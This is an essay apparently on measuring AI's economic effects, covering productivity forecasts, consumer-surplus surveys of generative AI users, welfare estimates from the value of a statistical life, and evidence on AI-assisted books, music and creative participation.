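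A stricter test of the theory will be possible once most firms use AI in their core work. If TFP in the most exposed industries is still no higher than its old trend several years after that, reorganisation will no longer be a good explanation. It is hard to decide when to start counting, though. Jonathan Haskel, a co-author of a study that Keynes describes, counts from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone who counts from 2017 should expect results sooner than someone who counts from ChatGPT's release.

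### Which forecasts the record can rule out

National statistics can rule out large effects much faster than small ones. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year differs from trend by one percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. An effect of 1.5 points a year would then take about two years to detect at the usual level of statistical significance, while an effect of 0.5 points would take 16 years and one of 0.1 points would take 400. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year and CBO's 0.1 are therefore too small to detect in these figures, and a small effect today does not show that either forecast is right.

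AI is very unlikely to be adding 1.5 points a year to productivity growth already. Productivity grew by about 2.1% over the past year, so if AI had added 1.5 points, growth without it would have been only 0.6%, well below the weak average from 2007 to 2019. But Goldman Sachs and Anthropic forecast gains that large only once AI is widely used. Adoption is near 20% in the Census survey, so neither forecast has been tested yet.

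Events have already fallen behind the schedule in Epoch AI's default run, but Epoch's claim that partial automation would make growth explosive remains untested. The models of Davidson and colleagues are also untested, because AI still does a much smaller share of the work than they require.

The three scenarios for 2030 in Anthropic's model all start from the same position in mid-2026, so today's statistics cannot distinguish between them. In the model, automation also lowers labour's share of income. The BLS measure of that share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest since 1947. This fits the model, but the share falls by only 0.6 points by 2030 in the modest scenario, and higher profit margins could easily cause a drop that small without AI.

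## Benefits to users that GDP does not count

Productivity statistics cover what people produce for sale, so they miss most of what users gain from a free service. Suppose a woman uses a free chatbot to check her letters and help her son with homework, and would want at least $50 a month to give it up. She pays nothing, so the full $600 a year is consumer surplus, but her use barely affects GDP. If the company began charging $20 a month for the same chatbot and she kept using it, GDP would rise by $240 a year and her surplus would fall by the same amount.

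GDP can even fall when people become better off. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who used to buy a phone and a digital camera and now buys only a smartphone, at the price of the old phone. Spending falls by the price of the camera, and the buyer's surplus rises by the same amount. Worldwide shipments of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 24 million in 2016, while people took several times as many photographs. Statisticians can correct for this by treating the smartphone as a better phone at a lower effective price, but the United States began doing so only in 2018.

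### Paying people to give something up

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) adds such benefits to GDP. To estimate them, researchers offer people money to give up a service for a month. Each person gets one offer, of a randomly chosen amount, and accepts or refuses it. Researchers use the share of people who refuse each amount to estimate how much the service is worth across the whole group. Economists call the smallest payment a person would take their "willingness to accept."

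In 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 2,885 American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for 30 days. They carried out the choices of one participant in 200 and checked whether that person stayed off, so a careless answer could cost money. The median user wanted $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year. Counting that value for 202 million users adds $102 billion to GDP in 2017 and about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth since 2003. A second method, which also estimates what Facebook would have been worth to people before it existed, gives 0.11 points.

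The estimate for smartphone cameras is much larger, at 0.63 points a year, but it comes from a university laboratory in the Netherlands. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), from the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, describes how the researchers planned to seal some students' cameras with tape that would break if peeled off. Students may value a phone camera more than older people do.

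A common objection is that GDP already includes free services because advertising pays for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, however much those people enjoy the service, and that Wikipedia and much free software carry no advertising. Another objection is that users give up data and attention in exchange. People who dislike this should ask for less money to leave a service, so the method already accounts for it.

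### Stanford's estimate for generative AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for an amount between $1 and $500. They multiplied the average payment by the number of users and by twelve months. For March 2026 the calculation is:

$124.50 × 115 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

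Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports that the team's first estimate of this surplus, for 2024, was $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue for four large AI suppliers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* tracks the figure over time and gives the latest estimate.

| Survey | Average payment wanted, per month | US users | Surplus a year |
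|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly lower | over 122 million | $183 billion |

The number of users in the last row follows from the other two figures. Higher valuations produced much of the rise up to March 2026, and new users produced all of the rise after that.

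The total depends heavily on the 12% of users in March who refused even $500 to give up AI. The calculation treats them as wanting exactly $500, so they account for roughly half of the $124.50 average. The median user wanted only $11.40, and using the median instead of the average would reduce the surplus to about $16 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the median for Facebook because extreme answers can distort an average, and on that basis Facebook was worth several times as much as AI is now.

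The average is the right basis for a total if the answers are honest, since some people do depend on these tools for their living. But nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up, so respondents could refuse $500 without losing any real money. The choice between average and median also affects the comparison with revenue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users receive most of the benefit, because the average-based surplus is many times the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on these tools in 2025. The median-based surplus is only slightly larger than that revenue.

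Multiplying the monthly value by twelve to get an annual figure adds more uncertainty. People might want more than twelve monthly payments to go without AI for a year, because they would have to change how they work. But in hypothetical questions about Facebook, people valued a year at only about ten times as much as a month. A factor of ten would lower the latest AI estimate from $183 billion to about $153 billion. The estimate is too low in other ways, because the count of users leaves out people over 64, and respondents may have forgotten the AI built into search engines and customer service.

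### Why the surplus does not add to Acemoglu's gain

The 0.66% TFP gain that Acemoglu forecasts would be worth about $210 billion a year in a $32 trillion economy. The estimated surplus for 2026 is already almost as large, but adding the two would give a misleading total of about $390 billion.

Part of the surplus is already in GDP. Almost half of the users in the March survey used AI for their jobs, and those users valued it more than others did. If a freelance translator earns an extra $300 a month with AI, she will want at least $300 to give it up. Her extra earnings count in GDP and the payment she demands counts in the surplus, so adding the surplus to GDP counts the $300 twice.

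GDP also leaves out the consumer surplus from other goods. Tap water costs a household a few dollars a week and is worth far more. Counting the surplus from AI but not from water makes AI look larger relative to the economy than it is. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* makes a similar objection to GDP-B's growth figures, because the surplus from goods it did not survey may have fallen in the same years.

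Acemoglu's gain arrives over ten years, while the surplus already exists, so the yearly increase in surplus is the figure to compare with his growth estimate. The surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2% of GDP, roughly three times the 0.07 points a year he expects from TFP. The median-based surplus rose by only about $12 billion in the eight months to March 2026, or 0.04% of GDP. The yearly increase in benefits to users could therefore be as large as the lowest growth forecasts, but it is small next to the 1.5 points a year that Goldman Sachs expects.

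### When entirely new goods appear

Choice experiments can value only services that people already use. AI might also lead to goods that nobody can buy today, such as cures for currently incurable diseases. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes Philip Trammell and Charles Jones's example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure now. Extra income would not have saved him, because antibiotics did not exist.

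*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) shows how real GDP can give the wrong answer when a new good is invented. In its example, people at first consume only food, and food production becomes 5% more efficient each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, whose efficiency improves by only 1% a year. As food gets cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on concerts. Real GDP growth is the average of the two goods' growth rates, weighted by spending, so it falls from about 4.2% when food takes 80% of spending to about 1.8% when concerts do.

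*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives the example of an economy that produces only food and would grow at 5% forever if nobody invented the string quartet. Without music, GDP would eventually be far higher, but people would be worse off because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy food. Similarly, even if AI greatly accelerated the economy's capacity to produce, GDP growth could slow if people moved their spending to new goods whose output grew slowly. Forecasts of explosive growth that treat output as a single good leave out this possibility.

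Trammell and Jones propose measuring welfare with the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Economists estimate it partly from wages. If workers want $1,000 more a year to take a job that causes one additional death a year per 10,000 workers, then 10,000 workers together receive an extra $10 million for one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life.

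People will pay more to stay alive if the rest of their life is worth more to them. They will also pay more if they are rich enough that a dollar matters less. The value of a statistical life therefore equals:

welfare from the rest of a person's life ÷ welfare from one more dollar

To find the growth of welfare, Trammell and Jones need to know how fast the importance of a dollar changes. They infer it from saving. Suppose people care 1% less about next year than about this year and can earn 3% interest. They will save until an extra dollar next year matters 2% less to them than one today. This gives the formula:

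growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of a statistical life + yearly discount on the future − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars. With a discount rate of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, this implies that welfare grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. A second estimate, which ties the value of life to income, gives a fivefold rise. The usual method, which converts growth in consumption into welfare, gives only about a doubling.

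The formula needs no list of new goods and no correction for prices. If a new medicine, a useful AI system, cleaner air or greater political freedom makes life better, people should pay more to stay alive. Trammell and Jones suggest that benefits of AI missing from GDP may therefore show up in the value of a statistical life. But the formula cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, and people may also fear death more for reasons such as a loss of belief in an afterlife.

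The results are also very sensitive to the inputs, since an error of one percentage point in any of them changes estimated welfare growth by one point a year. Trammell and Jones set the interest rate one point above the rate on short-term US government debt. They calculate that if the right rate is four points above the government rate, welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940.

Even with its preferred inputs, a March 2026 draft estimates that welfare grew by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and shrank by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024. That would mean American welfare fell by about 20% over the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and many new medicines. A flaw in the data is more likely, because the figures up to 1980 come from census wages, while the 2024 figure of $13.7 million is a government estimate from a different source. Until economists have a consistent yearly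 series, the method can't detect an effect from AI of a few tenths of a percentage point.

### What people would pay and how well they live

The amount a person would demand to give something up also depends on habit. A heavy smoker might demand a large sum to stop smoking for a month, but this would not show that cigarettes improve his life. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave addiction and the loss of expertise out of their AI estimate. A programmer who uses AI for years and forgets how to work without it will want more money to give it up, so the measured surplus rises partly because she has lost a skill. About 22% of users in the March survey used AI for conversation, relationships, games or role play, where comfort and dependence are especially hard to tell apart.

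People may also use a product mainly because others do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) tested this on college students with real payments. The students valued their own access to TikTok and Instagram, so the standard measure showed a positive surplus. Counting the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use made the surplus negative.

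Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*, a summary of the research, reports that students who used TikTok would pay an average of $24 to have it switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included, for four weeks. The average was $43 when students who did not use TikTok were included. A student who values TikTok because all her friends are on it can still prefer that nobody had it.

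Parts of the AI market could work the same way. A job applicant may pay for AI-written cover letters only because other applicants do, and all of them might be happier if none of them did. The Stanford surveys cannot detect this, because respondents say how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. Asking users about a shutdown for everyone, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, would test for this.

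Using evidence on social media, Acemoglu estimates that AI products that manipulate people could raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. The 2% is more than he expects AI to add to GDP through cheaper work over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he simply assumes AI will do the same kind of harm as social media. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly writes on Marginal Revolution that he finds no empirical argument in the paper that most new AI products would be bad. He notes that people use image generators because they enjoy them, without pressure from friends.

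Cowen's example is persuasive for tools that people use alone, including tools for making pictures or songs for pleasure. It is weaker for AI that companies use to sell things or hold attention, where the customer is the advertiser and the user may never have chosen the product. Nobody has yet measured these products' share of the AI market.

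## Wider participation in creative work compared with growth estimates

AI tools let people make things they could not have made alone, such as a novel, a song, a picture or a phone app. Creative participation means the number and range of people who make such things, paid or unpaid. Some people argue that increasing it could matter more than faster growth because of the benefit to the makers. A retired teacher who writes her first novel with a chatbot's help may enjoy the work even if nobody buys the book. Neither GDP nor any estimate of what readers gain from the book includes that enjoyment.

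### Phelps on the rewards of creating

The economist Edmund Phelps, who won the Nobel prize in 2006, developed a version of this idea in *Mass Flourishing* (2013). He divides prosperity into a material part, which is growth in productivity and wages, and flourishing, which he defines as the "successful exercise of creativity and talents".

Phelps argues that Britain and the United States began to give large numbers of people the chance to flourish in the early nineteenth century, and that Germany and France did so later. Ordinary workers, as well as scientists and entrepreneurs, thought up and tried out new products and methods. Dull and lonely jobs gave way to careers with problems to solve, and people discovered abilities they had not known they had. In *Grassroots Dynamism* (2021), Phelps adds that people enjoy a pay rise far more when they brought it about themselves.

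Phelps thinks most ordinary people can flourish only through work, and he rejects the view that wealth and leisure are the highest goods. His theory therefore offers little support for counting an evening hobby as flourishing, with or without AI. His standard for jobs is modest. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Edmund Phelps* (2024), he says people need work with "occasional opportunities to use their creativity", which AI could provide without turning everyone into an artist.

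Phelps tested the theory with household surveys from 18 rich countries. He measured how many people wanted jobs that were interesting, involved initiative and brought change, and how many were satisfied with the jobs they had. The six countries with the most widespread job satisfaction all scored above average on wanting such jobs. With so few countries, many other differences between them could explain the pattern. The test also does not measure whether people in those countries create more.

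AI can provide or remove the kind of reward that Phelps describes. A nurse who uses AI to design a better ward schedule gains it, while a designer who used to draw and now checks pictures drawn by AI loses it. In his view, if AI took over most jobs, higher incomes would not make up for losing that reward. In INET's *Rekindling the Spirit of Innovation*, he criticises universal basic income and prefers work that helps people develop.

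### OpenAI's "Participation Economy"

OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for G20 ministers, applies a similar argument to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps. Most people who needed software development, design or market research used to have to join a large organisation, hire one or raise the money to build one. OpenAI argues that agents make these skills directly available to individuals, so a nurse, mechanic or teacher could turn what they know into a product without a technical team. Its example is an employee in its own finance department who could not code but used AI to build a planning tool for advertising forecasts.

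OpenAI's argument is mainly economic. It wants governments to track new businesses, wages, productivity and who can direct useful work. It also asks companies to measure whether employees gain more authority to solve problems, which is the proposal closest to Phelps's ideas. It proposes no measure of health, enjoyment or satisfaction with life. OpenAI sells the tools, and several policies it recommends, such as computing credits for new firms and wider government use of agents, would bring it customers.

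OpenAI's evidence that more people are already building things is thin. It estimates that at least 4 million Americans have run, started or planned a business with help from ChatGPT, but that includes people who have only planned a business, which is much easier than running one. More than a quarter of sampled users of Codex, its coding agent, had asked for at least one piece of work that would take a person over eight hours. OpenAI does not say how many of those requests led to finished work.

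### What people have made since AI tools spread

The best evidence on output concerns books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books on Amazon. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, and new travel books rose ninefold. Reimers and Waldfogel then ran previews of 48,193 books through software that detects AI writing. The share with some AI text was close to zero until 2022, then reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

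These figures count books, and no study here counts people. Authors who first published after 2022 used AI in over 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for established authors. But one person can now publish many books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year. It also tracks 385 author names that kept publishing AI-heavy books after the first one. Of these, 287 published more per month than before, and the most productive quarter accounted for about 60% of the later AI-heavy books. The number of titles has therefore grown faster than the number of authors, by an unknown amount.

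Readers have mostly ignored the new books. After allowing for category and publication date, Reimers and Waldfogel expect a book with AI text to collect 61% fewer ratings over six years than one without. Most of this gap arises because authors whose earlier books sold poorly are the most likely to use AI. Just over a third of the gap remains between books by the same author. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the models improved.

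One estimate of the value to readers compares all the books released in a year with only those free of AI text. The wider selection raised consumer surplus from new books by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how easily readers swap one book for another. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before, and the gains came from less popular books.

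The estimated gain has fallen considerably. In the January 2026 version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a research summary, gives 5%, or 10% if releases stay at their peak. The abstract of the newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain as only modest. All versions leave out the time readers spend searching through poor books. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) also predicts "a modest social gain", provided that readers can easily ignore the bad books.

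Music shows a wider gap between what people upload and what others want to hear. According to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, the streaming service Deezer received 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. By April 2026 it received 75,000 a day, which was 44% of all uploads. These tracks account for 1% to 3% of listening, and Deezer classes 85% of that as fraudulent, so genuine listening to AI music would be under 0.5% of the total. Deezer lowers this figure by keeping such tracks out of its recommendations, but many uploaders evidently want royalties more than self-expression.

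Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in software, where the number of new apps rose in four large marketplaces but the total use of new apps did not.

Makers may gain from their work even when its audience is small. In their January version, Reimers and Waldfogel list revenue and "whatever other gratifications come from producing a book" among an author's reasons for writing, but they estimate only what readers gain. Even the most thorough study of output therefore leaves out the reward to the maker, which is the central part of the participation claim. Authors who want readers may also be disappointed, because the number of books has grown much faster than the time people have to read them.

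### Better individual works that resemble each other

AI can improve individual works while making them less varied as a group. Reimers and Waldfogel cite experiments in which AI made writing more fluent and coherent but had mixed effects on its novelty and variety. In one, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI raised the creativity of individual writers of very short stories but made the stories less varied as a group. Each writer has a reason to accept the help, but nobody has a reason to consider its effect on the whole collection.

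Chakrabarty and colleagues found a related pattern in commercial fiction. They searched bestsellers for rare phrases, those that occur in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Successful books with a lot of AI text contained more of these borrowed phrases than successful books without AI text. Among the AI-heavy books, those with more of these phrases earned more.

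Extra books are worth less to readers when they are similar, since a tenth near-identical thriller adds little to the first nine. If AI makes books more alike, the lower end of Reimers and Waldfogel's range, 3.2%, is more realistic.

### Losses to people who create for a living

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured what happened to other authors by following 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon from January 2023 to March 2026. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half.

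These multiples exaggerate the change because the sample's first quarter, in 2023, contains only new books, while later quarters also contain older ones, which usually sell less. A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. On that measure, revenue per book without AI text fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text spread latest and least.

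Books without AI text lost the most ground in genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where all books compete for the same borrowers. This is consistent with AI books taking sales from them. But the study did not randomly assign AI to genres, so changes in readers' tastes could account for part of the loss.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors published more books after 2023, which they read as a sign that AI had not displaced them. Higher output is compatible with lower earnings per book, because an author who earns less per book may write more of them. In the newest version of their paper, they add that these authors published a stable number of books without AI text, so books with AI text account for the increase.

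Some authors may leave the market. The Week's *When bots write books* describes Jess Michaels, a romance author who has published 117 novels since 1999 and is considering giving up publishing because her sales have fallen so far.

Image makers have already reduced their output, according to three studies summarised by Reimers and Waldfogel. Goldberg and Lam found that AI brought more sellers and more variety to a large stock image marketplace, while the supply of images made without AI fell sharply. Kim, Jin and Lee found that established artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga drawings, produced less after image generators appeared. Peukert and colleagues found that photographers and illustrators supplied less when they learned that their work was training AI.

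Readers who pay less for novels keep part of what creators lose, so a calculation of total income should not subtract the whole loss. By Phelps's standard, however, an author who stops writing also loses a source of flourishing, which cheaper novels do not replace.

### Creative activity, health and wellbeing

People who sing, paint or write tend to report better health and more satisfaction with their lives than people who do not. This is probably partly because healthy people with money and free time find it easier to take up an art. Researchers can adjust for income and earlier health, but not for every reason someone takes one up.

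Trials with random assignment avoid the problem. In a British trial, Daisy Fancourt and Rosie Perkins assigned mothers with symptoms of postnatal depression to group singing, group play or their usual care. Among mothers with more severe symptoms, those who sang improved faster than those who received usual care. Group singing also provides company and a weekly appointment, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of making songs alone with software.

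The UK's culture ministry has a programme to put money values on culture and heritage so that officials can weigh them against other spending. It follows the Treasury's rules for assessing public projects, which value one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 per person per year in 2019 prices. Officials multiply that value by the estimated effect of an activity, so any error in the estimate carries over to the result. For example, if already contented people are more likely to paint, the calculation wrongly counts their contentment as a benefit of painting.

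### Prompting a model and practising a craft

Even if the arts are firmly linked to wellbeing, the link might not extend to people who type a request and receive a finished picture. Phelps attributes the rewards of creating to effort, such as overcoming obstacles, testing ideas and growing as a person. By this standard, the benefit depends on how much of the work the person still does. Someone who uses AI to correct the grammar of a memoir has still remembered, selected and arranged the events, while someone who asks for a finished memoir has done little of this.

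US copyright law also distinguishes between asking for a work and making one, though the rule concerns ownership. Reimers and Waldfogel report that the Copyright Office protects AI-assisted work if a person has decided enough of the expression, and that prompts alone are not enough.

There is no direct evidence on the makers' wellbeing. The nearest result comes from *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with professional illustrators. With AI, the illustrators produced decent work quickly, but further effort improved it much less than it would have without AI. Many stopped early and accepted a worse picture. If the reward of a craft comes from long effort that visibly improves the work, AI weakened the incentive to seek that reward.

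Professionals already have the skill, so the result may not carry over to beginners. Someone who cannot draw may finish a picture book only if they improve quickly at the start. A useful experiment would randomly assign beginners to learn drawing by hand, make pictures with AI or do neither, and a year later would compare their satisfaction, their skill and how many were still making anything.

### How much creative work would have to be worth

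Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by 1.5% over ten years, which would be worth about $480 billion a year in a $32 trillion economy. If 50 million Americans took up creative work because of AI, each would have to value it at $9,600 a year to match that gain. This is a rough illustration, and neither the 50 million nor the $9,600 is an estimate of what will happen. The table varies both numbers.

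| Gain in GDP | Value a year | 10 million new makers | 50 million | 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $160 billion | $16,000 each | $3,200 | $1,100 |
| 1.5% | $480 billion | $48,000 | $9,600 | $3,200 |
| 8.3% (Anthropic's substantial scenario) | $2.7 trillion | $266,000 | $53,000 | $17,700 |
| 16% (1.5 points a year for ten years) | $5.1 trillion | $512,000 | $102,000 | $34,000 |

Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year belongs in the last row, not the second. The value of wider creative participation could plausibly be comparable to the gains in the lowest forecasts. To match Goldman's forecast, 50 million people would each have to value participating at more than most American workers earn.

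Even $9,600 a year seems like a lot. To gain that much, a person who spends five hours a week on creative work would have to value each hour at $37 more than whatever it replaced, such as watching television. In the March 2026 survey, American AI users wanted an average of about $1,500 a year to give up all AI tools, and a median of about $140. Those answers should already include any pleasure people get from making things with AI. At $1,500 each, 50 million makers would gain $75 billion, or 0.2% of GDP.

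The Treasury's method equates $9,600 with a rise of roughly half a point in life satisfaction, after adjusting for inflation and the exchange rate. Losing a job typically lowers life satisfaction by about the same amount. A new hobby would have to keep life satisfaction about half a point higher every year for each of the 50 million people.

The number of people is equally uncertain. Amazon now receives about 200,000 more new e-books a month than in 2022, or 2.4 million a year. Even if a different American wrote each extra book, that would be about a twentieth of 50 million people. Most creative work is never put up for sale, though, and the total could be much larger if it includes birthday songs, family picture books and small programs that people write for themselves.

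The value to audiences adds little. The US arts and cultural sector produced $1.17 trillion in 2023, or 4.2% of GDP, according to Rita McGrath's *The Great Productivity Paradox*. If AI made everything the sector produces worth 7.2% more, the most generous use of Reimers and Waldfogel's figure, the gain would be about $84 billion.

The comparison shifts in favour of participation once depreciation is counted, because some of the extra GDP has to replace worn-out machines and outdated chips, and people cannot enjoy that part. If a quarter of the extra output went on this, the sum that participation has to match would fall from $480 billion to $360 billion, and the break-even value from $9,600 to $7,200.

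### Whether the comparison makes sense

People trade creative work against income. Musicians accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere, and amateurs turn down overtime to paint. Such choices show what an extra hour of creating is worth to a person, but not how much that person would lose by living without it entirely. Some people would still reject the calculation because they think creative work has no price. Phelps writes that what many call a "quality life" is no substitute for a life of exploring and creating, which implies that no amount of comfort makes up for its absence.

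The amount people would pay for something also depends on how much money they have. A person who earns $20,000 a year cannot offer $9,600 for anything but necessities, however much writing means to her. Adding up such offers therefore gives more weight to the creativity of rich people. The Treasury's method avoids this because it gives a point of life satisfaction the same value for everyone.

Others would say that growth supports creative work, since income pays for the free time, instruments and lessons that most of it requires. McGrath argues that AI could free people from routine work for cultural activity, which she suggests might be the "ultimate output" of a productive society. A richer society can afford more art, but it might not choose more free time. OpenAI expects that productivity gains may lead to more output rather than shorter working hours.

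Wider participation in creative work and economic growth overlap where makers earn money from their work, because GDP counts those earnings. They conflict where AI can do the whole job. A company that has AI write its advertisements alone may raise output per hour more than one whose staff write them with AI's help, but it leaves fewer people doing creative work. GDP grows fastest in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where AI does 90% of its work without a person. Under Phelps's theory, this would be a large loss, because most people would lose their main source of flourishing even as total income rose.

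Access to the tools limits who can benefit in either case. OpenAI warns of a "conversion gap", in which some people and firms turn AI into useful work much better than others. In June 2026, the firms that used its products most generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap may be just as wide between individuals. OpenAI's median researcher used about $600 worth of coding agents a day in August, far more than most amateurs could pay, so the people with the most to gain from new creative abilities may have only the weakest tools.
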